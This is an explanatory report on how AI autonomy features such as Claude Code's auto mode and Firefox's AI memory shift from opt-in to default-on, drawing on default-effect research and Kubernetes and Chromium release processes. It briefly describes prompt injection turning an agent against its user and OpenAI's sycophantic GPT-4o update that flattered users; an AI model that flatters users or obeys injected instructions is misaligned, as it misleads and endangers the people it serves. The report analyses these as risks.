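# How AI autonomy features move from opt-in previews to default-on settings

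## What changes when an AI feature goes from opt-in to on by default?

In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic released auto mode as a preview that users had to switch on. The setting lets its programming agent, Claude Code, run commands without asking the user each time. Since 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), so most individual subscribers now get it unless they choose otherwise.

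A default is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen one. An *opt-in* feature stays off until a user, or an administrator acting for an organisation, switches it on, while a *default-on* (or opt-out) feature stays on until one of them switches it off. Makers of AI products often introduce a feature as opt-in and later make it default-on. This report covers *autonomy features*, which let an AI system remember, decide or act with less instruction or approval from its user.

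Memory is the least conspicuous of these features. An assistant with memory carries information from one conversation into later ones, so the user doesn't have to repeat it. Some versions also draw on what the user does elsewhere. Mozilla's Firefox browser, for example, has a type of window called Smart Window with a built-in assistant. According to the *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, it infers a person's interests from their chats with the assistant and the websites they have visited, including sites opened in ordinary windows but not private ones.

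Other autonomy features let an AI take actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. An agent acts through software called tools, and a *tool call* is one such action, such as running a command or editing a file. An *agent mode* is a setting in which an assistant uses tools to carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering.

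A *permission prompt* is a dialogue that stops the agent until the user allows or refuses a tool call. By default, Claude Code originally showed one before every file write and shell command. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch post, describes that default as deliberately conservative. *Auto-approval* means letting tool calls run without the prompt. Sometimes nothing replaces the prompt, but in auto mode a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions and blocks those it rates as risky. People who have seen many prompts tend to approve them without reading, which is called *approval fatigue*. An agent that runs without prompts can do more harm through *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, to turn it against its user.

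### The states a feature can be in

"Opt-in" and "default-on" leave out several conditions that matter in practice.

| State | What a person who does nothing gets | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing: the product lacks the feature, or an administrator has removed it | The user has no choice to make |
| Available by default | A visible button or menu entry, with the feature inactive | Choosing the feature |
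| Opt-in preview | At most an invitation to try something unfinished | Switching it on, sometimes after accepting extra terms |
| Generally available | A finished, supported feature that may be on or off | Depends on the setting |
| Default-on | The feature, active | Finding the control and switching it off |
| On with no way to refuse | The feature, active | Giving up the product |

Unlike the other rows, the fourth describes what the maker promises about a feature. A "preview" (or "beta") is labeled unfinished and usually reaches a limited audience, while "general availability" means the maker offers and supports the feature as a finished product. Neither label determines whether the feature is on, since a company can leave a finished feature off permanently or turn on an unfinished one for everybody. During a *staged rollout*, in which the maker releases a change to a growing share of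 users while watching for problems, the feature may also be on for one customer and off for another with the same product.

A feature's state also depends on whose choice counts. Organisations usually hold a *tenant*, a separate space in a shared cloud service that their own administrators govern. An administrator can remove auto mode from developers' menus in Claude Code, so the feature can be absent at one firm and default-on at another. *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation, distinguishes two phrases. On Team and Enterprise plans auto mode is "available by default", meaning that developers can select it unless an administrator forbids it. The "built-in starting permission mode" is the one in which a session begins when nobody has set anything. A news report could easily describe both as "on by default", although only the second takes effect without anyone choosing it.

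### Firefox and the word "enabled"

Firefox users have argued over what counts as opt-in. In December 2025, after a backlash against the AI plans of Mozilla's new chief executive, Firefox developer Jake Archibald said publicly that all upcoming AI features would be opt-in. AlternativeTo's *After backlash over Firefox AI plans* (2025) records that he immediately recognized people could disagree about whether a toolbar button that appears by default already counts as participation.

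The promised controls arrived in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026, according to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*. A settings panel lists the browser's generative AI features, which at launch were translation, descriptions of images in PDF files, tab group suggestions, key points in link previews and a sidebar chatbot. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines the panel's labels. "Available" means the user can see and use the feature. "Enabled" means the user has opted in. "Blocked" means the user can't see or use the feature, and Firefox deletes any AI models it had downloaded for it. One switch blocks all the listed features and any that Mozilla adds later, though users can still exempt individual features, such as translation. The panel leaves out older machine learning that ranks or classifies things, and the switch does not stop browser extensions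 from using outside AI services. Mozilla still offered the single switch in September 2026, according to *AI on your terms*.

The labels did not settle whether Firefox's AI features were opt-in. In *AI features seem to be opt-out instead of opt-in*, a post on Mozilla's support forum, a longtime user complained that an update had turned on AI features and that they had to go into the settings to block them. Another user replied that the default, "Available", literally means opt-in because the feature does nothing in that state. People had already had the same argument in the Mastodon thread *AI Controls (formerly 'kill switch') are landing in today's Firefox Nightly*. There, Mozilla's account for web developers said that using and downloading the AI was opt-in, but the offer to do so was not. It said it mostly avoided the term "opt-in" because people define it differently. The account's most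 persistent critic eventually accepted that the tab-grouping feature was opt-in, but then objected to having AI in the browser at all.

The two sides largely agreed about what the software did but disagreed about whether the processing or the invitation to start it had to be off. Both positions have some merit. A visible button takes attention and steers people towards use, and one participant told firefoxwebdevs, the Mozilla account, that they wanted the block active from the start. In response to a similar proposal, for a pop-up with "activate" and "dismiss" buttons, the person writing for the account worried that people would dismiss it on seeing the word AI and miss useful features such as translation, but admitted to guessing a little. Under the definitions used here, Firefox's "Available" means available by default, which is neither absent nor default-on. "Enabled by default" can mean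 that a button is visible, that a feature will work at the first click without further set-up, or that it runs unasked, so a claim about a product's defaults is of little use unless it specifies which.

An opt-in feature can also contain default-on parts. Mozilla's Smart Window, an assistant still in beta testing in September 2026, is opt-in. But a reviewer for It's FOSS, a Linux and open-source news site, found the boxes for learning from chats and from "Browsing activity across Firefox" already ticked on the set-up screen, so the reviewer had to opt out of the assistant's memory.

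### What the step changes when the model stays the same

A feature can move from opt-in to default-on without any change to the AI model or the feature's code. In Claude Code, the starting mode is a single value, which any user can override with one line in a settings file. Feng and colleagues' main argument is that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for organisations, with an "allowed autonomy level" that defines what a system may do in deployment, whatever it is technically able to do.

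In practice, a feature can also change before it becomes the default. Between March and August, Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier after outside testing and released newer models, so the feature that became the default was better than the one it had previewed. People who had opted in would have received those improvements anyway. Changing the default extended the feature to people who had not opted in.

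Anthropic released the preview on 24 March, according to AI News Hub's *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls* (2026). To use it, developers had to start the program with a special option or turn the mode on in the settings, and then select it. The launch post advised using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage. Developers who opted in therefore had some idea of what they were switching on. The August default also reached people who had never heard of auto mode and whose agent might be working on data with no backup. A good record among those who opted in is therefore weaker evidence about everyone else than the number of people who opted in would suggest.

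Turning a feature on by default also shifts the initial choice from the user to the maker, though the user can reverse it. A user who does nothing is now treated as having accepted the feature rather than refused it. This matters in deciding who should be responsible if the agent deletes the wrong files.

The change also affects what new users consider normal. In March, Claude Code normally asked before each action, and auto mode was the exception. In late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed the old behaviour as "Manual", one mode among several, though its value in the configuration files was still `default`. Someone who installs the program now has no reason to think that Anthropic took the prompts away.

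### Four choices inside one step

A company that turns an AI feature on by default has to make at least four decisions, and it can be cautious about one and careless about another.

The maker must decide whom the change covers. It can apply a new default only to new accounts. Anthropic instead applied it plan by plan to new sessions, including those of existing customers. In August, auto mode stayed opt-in for Enterprise customers and those who use Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. By late November, the documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider, for anyone running a recent enough version. Organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, still started in Manual mode.

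A vendor must also decide what happens to users' earlier settings. Anthropic leaves a user's own saved default in place. On some plans, the program asks once whether to switch and keeps the old default if the user declines. Mozilla promises that AI preferences in Firefox will survive updates. These protections cover only people who have recorded a preference. The software can't distinguish a developer who never touched the setting because they liked the old prompts from one who had no opinion, so the new default applies to both.

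Notice can range from nothing to a question that the user must answer. Anthropic announced the August change a week ahead and promised to notify Enterprise administrators before it reached them. Individual users get a notice inside the product. In a terminal, it appears once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode because of the new default. In the code editor VS Code, it is a card that stays until the user dismisses it. Anthropic doesn't ask for consent in either case, and the terminal notice is a single line that is easy to miss on a busy screen.

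The last choice is how hard the feature is to switch off and how long it stays off. In a Claude Code terminal, one key combination exits auto mode for the current session, but a lasting change requires editing a settings file. Firefox's single switch also covers future AI features, so users don't have to refuse each new one. Memory is harder to undo because existing memories remain. Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window* explains that turning off learning by unticking both boxes stops only new memories; the assistant keeps using the old ones by default until the user deletes them.

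### A scale for comparing features

How much these changes matter depends on how much autonomy the feature adds. Engineers have graded automation at least since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several current scales for AI, some of which grade the agent's performance on tasks or its role. Feng and colleagues instead grade the user's role, in five levels. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares planning and execution and can take over at any point. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot get past an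 obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses these levels to classify products on the market, and separately records which actions need approval and whether one approval covers all later ones. Memory alone barely changes a product's level, since the user still starts and directs each task. An agent mode can move an assistant from level 1 to level 2 or 3. Approval before every action is a level 1 control, and auto-approval can move a coding agent from there to something close to level 4.

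A product with several modes therefore has no single level of autonomy, and its default sets the level at which new users start. Under the TrustX framework, higher levels require more rigorous governance. Changing the default can raise the level for many people in one day, with no new model or feature to examine. How do companies and outside bodies currently review that change, if they review it at all? Does it need a review separate from the one the feature went through as a preview?

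## How much do defaults decide what people use?

Experiments on other kinds of choice show that many people tend to keep whatever option is already set, so changing a default can change what people use. The size of this effect varies enormously from one choice to another, though, and many Claude Code users had switched away from the cautious default long before Anthropic changed it.

### Pensions and organ donation

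Some of the best-known evidence comes from American workplace pensions. An employer that offers a 401(k), a retirement savings account, can wait for new employees to sign up, or it can enrol them automatically and let them opt out. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared the two arrangements. Employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019).

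Joining a plan doesn't always mean saving more. An employer that enrols people automatically also picks their contribution rate and investment, and some people would have chosen a higher rate themselves. People can also stop contributing later or take money out. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) used several years of administrative records from three large firms to study whether employees joined and how much they saved and accumulated. In 2024, Choi and other economists found that automatic enrolment had smaller long-run effects on savings than the early research had suggested.

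In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. A second group imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they refused, and 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% said yes. Anyone could change the answer with a mouse click, so effort explains little of the difference. The third group's result suggests that the opt-in default held agreement below what people would choose for themselves. A software company can't assume that its feature is equally popular, but it could find out by asking a sample of users to choose with nothing preselected.

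Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Between 4% and 28% of the population had agreed to be donors in countries where people had to opt in, while 86% to almost 100% were counted as donors in countries where people had to opt out. Their chart of these figures became famous, and Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent researchers misinterpret it. He quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, who described the chart as showing the share of people willing to donate. For the opt-out countries, it shows the share who hadn't refused, including people who had never thought about it.

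The effect on actual donations was much smaller. Using data from 1991 to 2001 and allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised donation rates from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or about 16%. In most countries the family can still refuse, and a hospital needs the staff and equipment to use the organs. The review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that procure organs.

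A company's count of accounts with an autonomy feature switched on needs the same caution. Once the feature is default-on, the count includes everyone who never looked at the setting, so it doesn't measure how many people want the feature. The comparison with organ donation is imperfect, though, because a donor's registration has no effect until doctors and relatives act on it, perhaps decades later, whereas auto-approval applies to the next command the agent runs. The default may therefore affect what happens more directly in a coding agent than in a transplant system.

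### How large is the effect on average?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined studies that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. Their search, which ended in May 2017, produced 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake of the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations. That is a large effect for this field; a meta-analysis of measures to encourage healthy eating found an effect of 0.23. In the 38 sets of results that recorded a yes-or-no choice, uptake was on average about 27 percentage points higher with the opt-out version.

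In 46 of the 58 studies behind that average, the opt-out default significantly increased uptake, while ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant decrease. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so nearly all of it came from real differences between the studies. Defaults had more influence on consumer purchases and probably less on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold their consumer preferences less firmly. The effect did not detectably differ between laboratory and field studies, or between choices made online and elsewhere. After the researchers allowed for all these characteristics, most of the variation remained unexplained.

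Published averages can also exaggerate an effect, because journals prefer striking results and researchers may not publish weak ones. Most of the debate about this concerns *nudges*, which include defaults and other ways of steering people without removing any of their options. Mertens and others published a meta-analysis of nudges that, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, drew on more than 200 studies and 440 measured effects. They concluded that nudging worked, despite moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied a different correction to the same data and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), including Goldstein, who co-wrote the organ donation research, also rejected the optimistic reading in *No reason to expect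 large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

Government trials allow a check that doesn't depend on what journals accept. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test such measures in public services. The 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people. Nudges in academic journals had raised uptake by an average of 8.7 percentage points, but those in the nudge units' trials raised it by an average of 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by studies too small to detect modest effects. Most of the rest came from differences in the kinds of nudge tested.

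Neither correction should be applied directly to defaults, because both results average over many kinds of nudge, and a default could easily have a larger effect than, say, a reworded letter. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for missing studies and found that, if anything, results with larger effects were missing. Adding estimates for these would have raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80 standard deviations. They advise caution about this finding, since such tests are less reliable when results vary so much. A newer meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58, but from only 14 observations and with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The evidence that defaults usually increase uptake is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number. The 27-point figure summarises published experiments that all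 predate today's AI agents, so a company could only guess whether its own setting would produce the same shift.

### Why people keep a default

Researchers have proposed three reasons why people keep a default, and more than one can apply to the same choice. The three reasons lead to different predictions about AI settings.

The simplest explanation for why people keep defaults is effort. Keeping a default takes none, so people should be more likely to keep it when the alternative is hard to reach. In an extreme case, people in Chile could once refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement. In Claude Code, leaving auto mode for one session is easier than leaving it for good. If effort is what matters, some developers who dislike auto mode will switch it off when they're worried about a task and otherwise put up with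 it.

People may also take a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Someone new to coding agents could reasonably infer that Anthropic wouldn't start sessions in auto mode if it thought doing so was reckless. This effect should be strongest among people who know little about the feature and trust its maker, and weaker among people such as the Firefox users who distrusted Mozilla's AI plans. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted those presenting the choice.

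The third explanation treats the default as a reference point. People tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, and the default determines which changes feel like losses. A developer who is used to permission prompts may feel that auto mode takes away some control, while someone who starts with auto mode would be more likely to notice the time prompts take. A company should therefore meet less resistance if it changes the default only for new accounts. With memory, the reference point moves as the assistant stores more about the user's projects, so switching memory off after several months means losing the use of that information.

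Jachimowicz and colleagues compared the three explanations by having two trained coders rate how much each study's design relied on each one. Defaults had larger effects in studies that presented them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. Effort made no detectable difference. The researchers warn that these ratings are rough and that experiments have rarely varied how hard it is to switch. The result is therefore limited evidence about software, where the alternative may be several menus away. In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, measures that made an option less convenient had an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations, based on only five observations.

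The effect of a default also depends on how much time people have to decide. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested this in four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. People were more likely to accept the default when they had little time, but its advantage was trivial or absent when they had more. Developers who see a notice at the top of a Claude Code session have opened the program to do something else, so most will probably deal with it quickly. Repeated permission prompts give the same developers many chances to reconsider the setting behind them.

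### Defaults that need attention every day

Developers don't keep every default in their coding tools. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Only 27% said they usually used the tool's default AI model, and 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task. Developers notice differences in cost and quality between models, so they have a reason to revisit this choice. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but they suggest that a default has limited influence on engaged users when the choice is visible and its consequences appear quickly.

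Permission prompts give developers an even stronger reason to revisit a setting. An employee can forget about a pension plan after enrolling, but a developer who keeps the prompts has to answer them. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. They approve 97% of the prompts they see, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of these are probably for safe, routine commands. The default therefore interrupts developers who seldom have reason to refuse anything.

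Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 before auto mode existed, shows what users did under that default. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build on its models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. In all of those sessions, the user had deliberately switched away from the default.

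The cautious default clearly had some effect, since roughly four in five sessions among newer users still involved some manual approval. But it had less effect on people with more experience of the prompts, whereas it's hard to imagine 40% of employees leaving a pension plan because they had been in it for a while. The most plausible explanation is that people are less likely to keep a default that requires effort at every action than one they meet only once. People usually avoid effort by keeping a default, but here they could avoid it by switching.

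Anthropic emphasises a different explanation, that users gradually come to trust the agent. It also suggests that some were adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. The data can't separate these possibilities. They also don't show that the typical user changes this way, because people who dislike working with an agent are likely to stop long before their 750th session. The analysis covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

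Other results in the same study fit the explanation based on effort. On Anthropic's API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but also that experienced users may do more of the complex work. An AI model classified the tool calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the true percentages may be lower.

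Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so many turns may have needed no correction, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users also interrupt only after the agent has started, which is soon enough to stop a misguided redesign but may be too late to stop a command that deletes files.

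Developers who keep the prompts on don't always read them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly more careful about approving its actions, and those who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Counting the sessions in which prompts remain on therefore overstates how much developers check.

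Users also differ a great deal in how much autonomy they want to give agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the independence they allowed their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only about 2%. Shukla (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 software engineers and found that the level of oversight they wanted kept changing, and that having to adjust it frustrated them. In response, Shukla built a coding agent that adjusts its own autonomy based on how the developer reacted in earlier sessions. With preferences this varied, any single default will suit many users badly, and how many of them change it will depend on how much trouble the default causes them.

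With auto-approval, some users are more likely than others to notice that the default is wrong for them. A developer who finds the prompts too cautious is reminded of this by every prompt, but one for whom auto mode is too permissive may not find out until there is an accident. Users should therefore be less likely to switch away from auto mode than they were from the prompts, even if equal numbers prefer each. Comparing the same users before and after August 2026 could test this prediction, if the comparison separated those who decided to keep auto mode from those who never noticed the change.

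Users are probably even less likely to turn off memory when it is on by default. It doesn't interrupt anyone, and it becomes more useful as it accumulates. Its main drawback is reduced privacy, and a user may never find out which remembered detail shaped an answer. Of the autonomy features discussed here, memory is most like the pension plan, because people face the choice once, if at all, and have little reason to return to it.

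## How do software companies decide that a feature is ready to be the default?

Software companies usually release a feature in stages, and many publish who gets the feature at each stage, what support comes with it and who bears the risk. These rules cover the stages up to general availability well, but they cover the next step in much less detail, when companies turn the feature on for people who never asked for it. Two open-source projects, Kubernetes and Chromium, have written conditions for that step, though they wrote them for software that differs from an AI agent in important ways.

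### From the company's own staff to general availability

The first users are normally the company's employees. They report faults quickly, and the company can drop the feature without breaking a promise to a customer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's "vibe checks", in which internal experts spend time with each new model before launch. Employees know the product far better than most customers do, so they can't show how a beginner will use it.

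In a limited preview, the company invites a few customers to try the feature. GitHub (2024), Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, calls this a private preview and doesn't announce it publicly. Microsoft's terms for early-access previews on its Azure cloud service, updated in June 2026, require confidentiality and forbid customers from using the feature in live operations. The company now learns how well the feature works for people outside the company, but only from a few customers.

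Any eligible customer can opt in to a public preview, but they get little protection if something goes wrong. GitHub warns in its pre-release terms that the software may delete or corrupt data. It doesn't guarantee uptime or owe technical support, and it limits its liability to $500 in direct damages. Google Cloud also makes no commitment to support its previews, which last about six months on average. Microsoft warns that the preview AI models in its Foundry service may behave unexpectedly and that users may find the models' safeguards easier to get around.

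These terms also limit what a company can learn from a preview. GitHub's terms forbid customers from using pre-release software in production, meaning for live work such as processing their own customers' data. If customers follow the rule, the company mostly learns how the feature behaves on test projects, where a deleted file does little harm. If they ignore it, the company gets better evidence, but at the customers' risk.

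When a feature becomes generally available, its maker takes on more responsibility. GitHub fully supports generally available features of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, and recommends them for production. Google Cloud applies its service-level agreement, a contractual promise about reliability, where one exists. Some generally available features are still restricted, though. Google offers some in its Maps Platform to only a limited group of customers. General availability lets a maker observe the feature in real work, but if the feature is off by default, the evidence still comes from people who chose to use it.

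Making the feature default-on then enlarges the audience, but it need not alter the support or the contract.

### Zendesk's two decisions

Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, made its AI agent tickets generally available four months before it started turning them on by default. These tickets show conversations between customers and an AI agent as read-only records in the system that human staff use. According to Zendesk (2026), accounts could leave the feature off when it became generally available on 7 October 2025. In January 2026, the company announced that it would switch the feature on between 18 and 23 February for customers on six of its "Pods", the groups of servers that host their accounts. Those customers could switch it off until 4 May. After that, the feature would be on for almost all customers, who would be unable to turn it off.

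Zendesk thus planned to take a finished feature from optional to default-on to compulsory in under seven months, without changing its release label. In the announcement, Zendesk justifies the change by saying the feature gives customers a view of every conversation, but provides no test results or usage figures. It does acknowledge that the tickets count towards an account's storage allowance, and that customers who switched them off would lose sight of AI-only conversations in Zendesk's quality-review tool until May. The risk was fairly low, because the feature shows what an AI agent has done and doesn't let it do more.

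GitHub decides whether an AI model in Copilot is generally available separately from whether it is on by default. It has announced a policy setting for its business plans that determines whether a generally available model is enabled when an administrator hasn't configured it.

### What a company can measure before everyone has the feature

A company can put a feature's code on every user's machine long before anyone sees the feature, using a *feature flag*, a setting that turns the code on or off. With a flag, the company can often return to the earlier state, called *rollback*, without releasing new software.

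Flags also let companies run staged rollouts and *A/B tests*. An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions and compares what they do. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) explains that a standard A/B test measures how people use the feature itself, whereas a staged rollout tracks the product's core usage and technical performance to catch damage before it reaches everyone. Engineers call measures that must not get worse *guardrail metrics*. A team testing a faster agent might stop the rollout if crashes or cancellations rose, even if the agent was popular.

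Random assignment avoids one problem with previews, which is that their users have volunteered. A company could randomise the default itself, starting some users with auto-approval and others with permission prompts, and follow everyone in both groups, including users who change the setting. The results would be much better evidence about a new default than the experience of people who opted in.

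But a test can easily miss rare harm. Suppose auto-approval destroys someone's work once in every 100,000 sessions. A test of 10,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including an accident, and the company would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance. If the product ran ten million sessions a day, about 100 accidents would happen daily. Even if an accident happened during the test, the company might not count it against the feature, since developers also lose files without auto-approval.

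Other harms happen after the test ends or don't show up in the measurements. An assistant might store a user's medical detail during a two-week test and mention it in front of a colleague six months later. A user whose agent has leaked a password through prompt injection may never find out, and will keep using the product as before. Some harms can even increase measured engagement, because someone whose agent has deleted a file may spend the afternoon using the same agent to rebuild it.

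In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI had run a small A/B test, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

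OpenAI explained that its A/B tests lacked the right signals and that it had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. The tests were probably also somewhat circular, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the update, then tested partly whether users liked the result. The company has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good, and to add an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases. The alpha test should produce more detailed feedback, but only from volunteers.

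OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This quick response worked because the problem was visible in ordinary conversations. A slower or better hidden fault would have given the company no reason to act. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) pointed out that automatic rollback depends on a meaningful signal of quality, which companies often lack for the AI models they deploy. Rollback also can't undo what an agent has already done, such as deleting a database the day before the company restores permission prompts.

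### Kubernetes and unfinished features

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications across groups of computers. Its developers put new features behind *feature gates*, which are on/off settings with published stages. An alpha feature is normally off, a beta feature is usually on but administrators can turn it off, and a stable feature eventually can no longer be turned off.

Until 2022, new beta APIs in Kubernetes were on by default. (An API is an interface through which other programs use the system.) On 3 May 2022, Kubernetes announced that new beta APIs would be off from version 1.24 unless an administrator enabled them (Kubernetes, 2022). *KEP-3136*, the enhancement proposal behind the rule, gives three reasons: beta APIs expose users to bugs, users have to adapt their systems when the final version arrives, and other software comes to depend on unfinished interfaces. The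 documentation already advised against using beta software in production. But in a survey, over 90% of administrators left these APIs on in production clusters, so the warning evidently did little to counteract the default.

Turning a feature on by default early can also weaken its developers' incentive to finish it. In *Require features to transition out of beta*, Eads (2019) told fellow Kubernetes developers that the incentive to stabilise a feature seemed to diminish once it was on by default, and pointed to features that had stayed in beta for a long time. An AI company under commercial pressure may behave differently from a project that relies on many contributors, but the concern applies to any product that reaches everyone while its maker still calls it a preview.

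The proposal says adoption will slow and calls this "a good thing, not a bad thing". It treats the possible loss of feedback as a real risk, but says enough people should still try beta APIs because over 30% of administrators had enabled even alpha features on some production clusters. It also says developers must explicitly ask for feedback before declaring an API stable.

The rule that beta APIs are off by default exempts those that were already on, along with new versions of them, and it doesn't change the defaults of other feature gates. A later Kubernetes proposal, *KEP-5241* (2025), covers those gates. Since version 1.34, a feature must meet all its functional, security, monitoring and testing requirements before it is turned on by default, and administrators must be able to disable it when it first becomes a default. *KEP-5241* argues that people can't be expected to follow every feature's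 stage, and that what matters to them is whether a production cluster accepts the feature by default.

The same proposal requires a separate gate for any significant capability that developers add later. In *What if we eliminate the beta stage for new features?*, an earlier discussion among the project's developers, one participant said that without a separate gate, an addition to a feature that is already on goes live immediately, and an administrator who finds it faulty has to switch off the whole feature, including the parts that work.

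Kubernetes developers have sometimes changed their minds about a default. A feature gate called WatchList was on by default in version 1.32, off in 1.33 and on again in 1.34, and it was in beta the whole time. Another, InOrderInformers, was on by default in version 1.33 while still in alpha. Anyone can find such exceptions in the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.35, which lists each gate's default separately from its stage, with the history of both.

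### Chromium and the "Intent to Ship"

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome and several other browsers, requires named people to approve a new default for features that websites can use. According to Chromium's *Launching Features*, developers first build a feature behind a flag and invite others to try it. They may then run an *origin trial*, in which website owners sign up to test the feature on their real visitors. Chrome for Developers' *What are Blink Intents?* explains that visitors don't have to do anything to activate it, so the website opts in on their behalf.

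Chromium developers who want to switch a feature on for everyone send an "Intent to Ship" to a public mailing list. They may enable it by default only after three "API owners" approve. These owners, listed at a link in Chromium's *Blink API owners*, decide whether the developers followed the process and whether the feature conflicts with the project's core values. They ask questions on the public list and explain decisions that might otherwise be unclear. Since 2023, the process has also included reviews for privacy, security, business use, debugging and testing (Stenback, 2023, *Launching streamlined intent process*).

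Chromium also limits experiments, so that developers can't make a feature the default just by enlarging a test. An experiment on 1% of people using the ordinary release of the browser needs one approval and an explanation. A larger one needs three approvals and should be exceptional. If developers plan to ship the feature gradually, that counts as shipping and needs the full approval.

The process doesn't cover changes that web developers can't notice. An AI assistant in the browser's own interface would therefore probably be exempt if it didn't affect how websites work. Google might still examine it in a separate Chrome launch review, which is particularly likely for features that affect security, privacy, legal matters or the interface. When Chromium wrote its guide, it was still working to make that review more open to people outside Google.

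### When the model changes behind the setting

Both projects mainly review features for compatibility and reliability, checking whether the code works and whether other developers can safely build on it. The code in a given version of Kubernetes doesn't change, so its test results stay relevant. An AI company, however, can replace the model behind a feature without changing the feature's name, button or default setting. In the year after OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI expected the sycophantic update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance.

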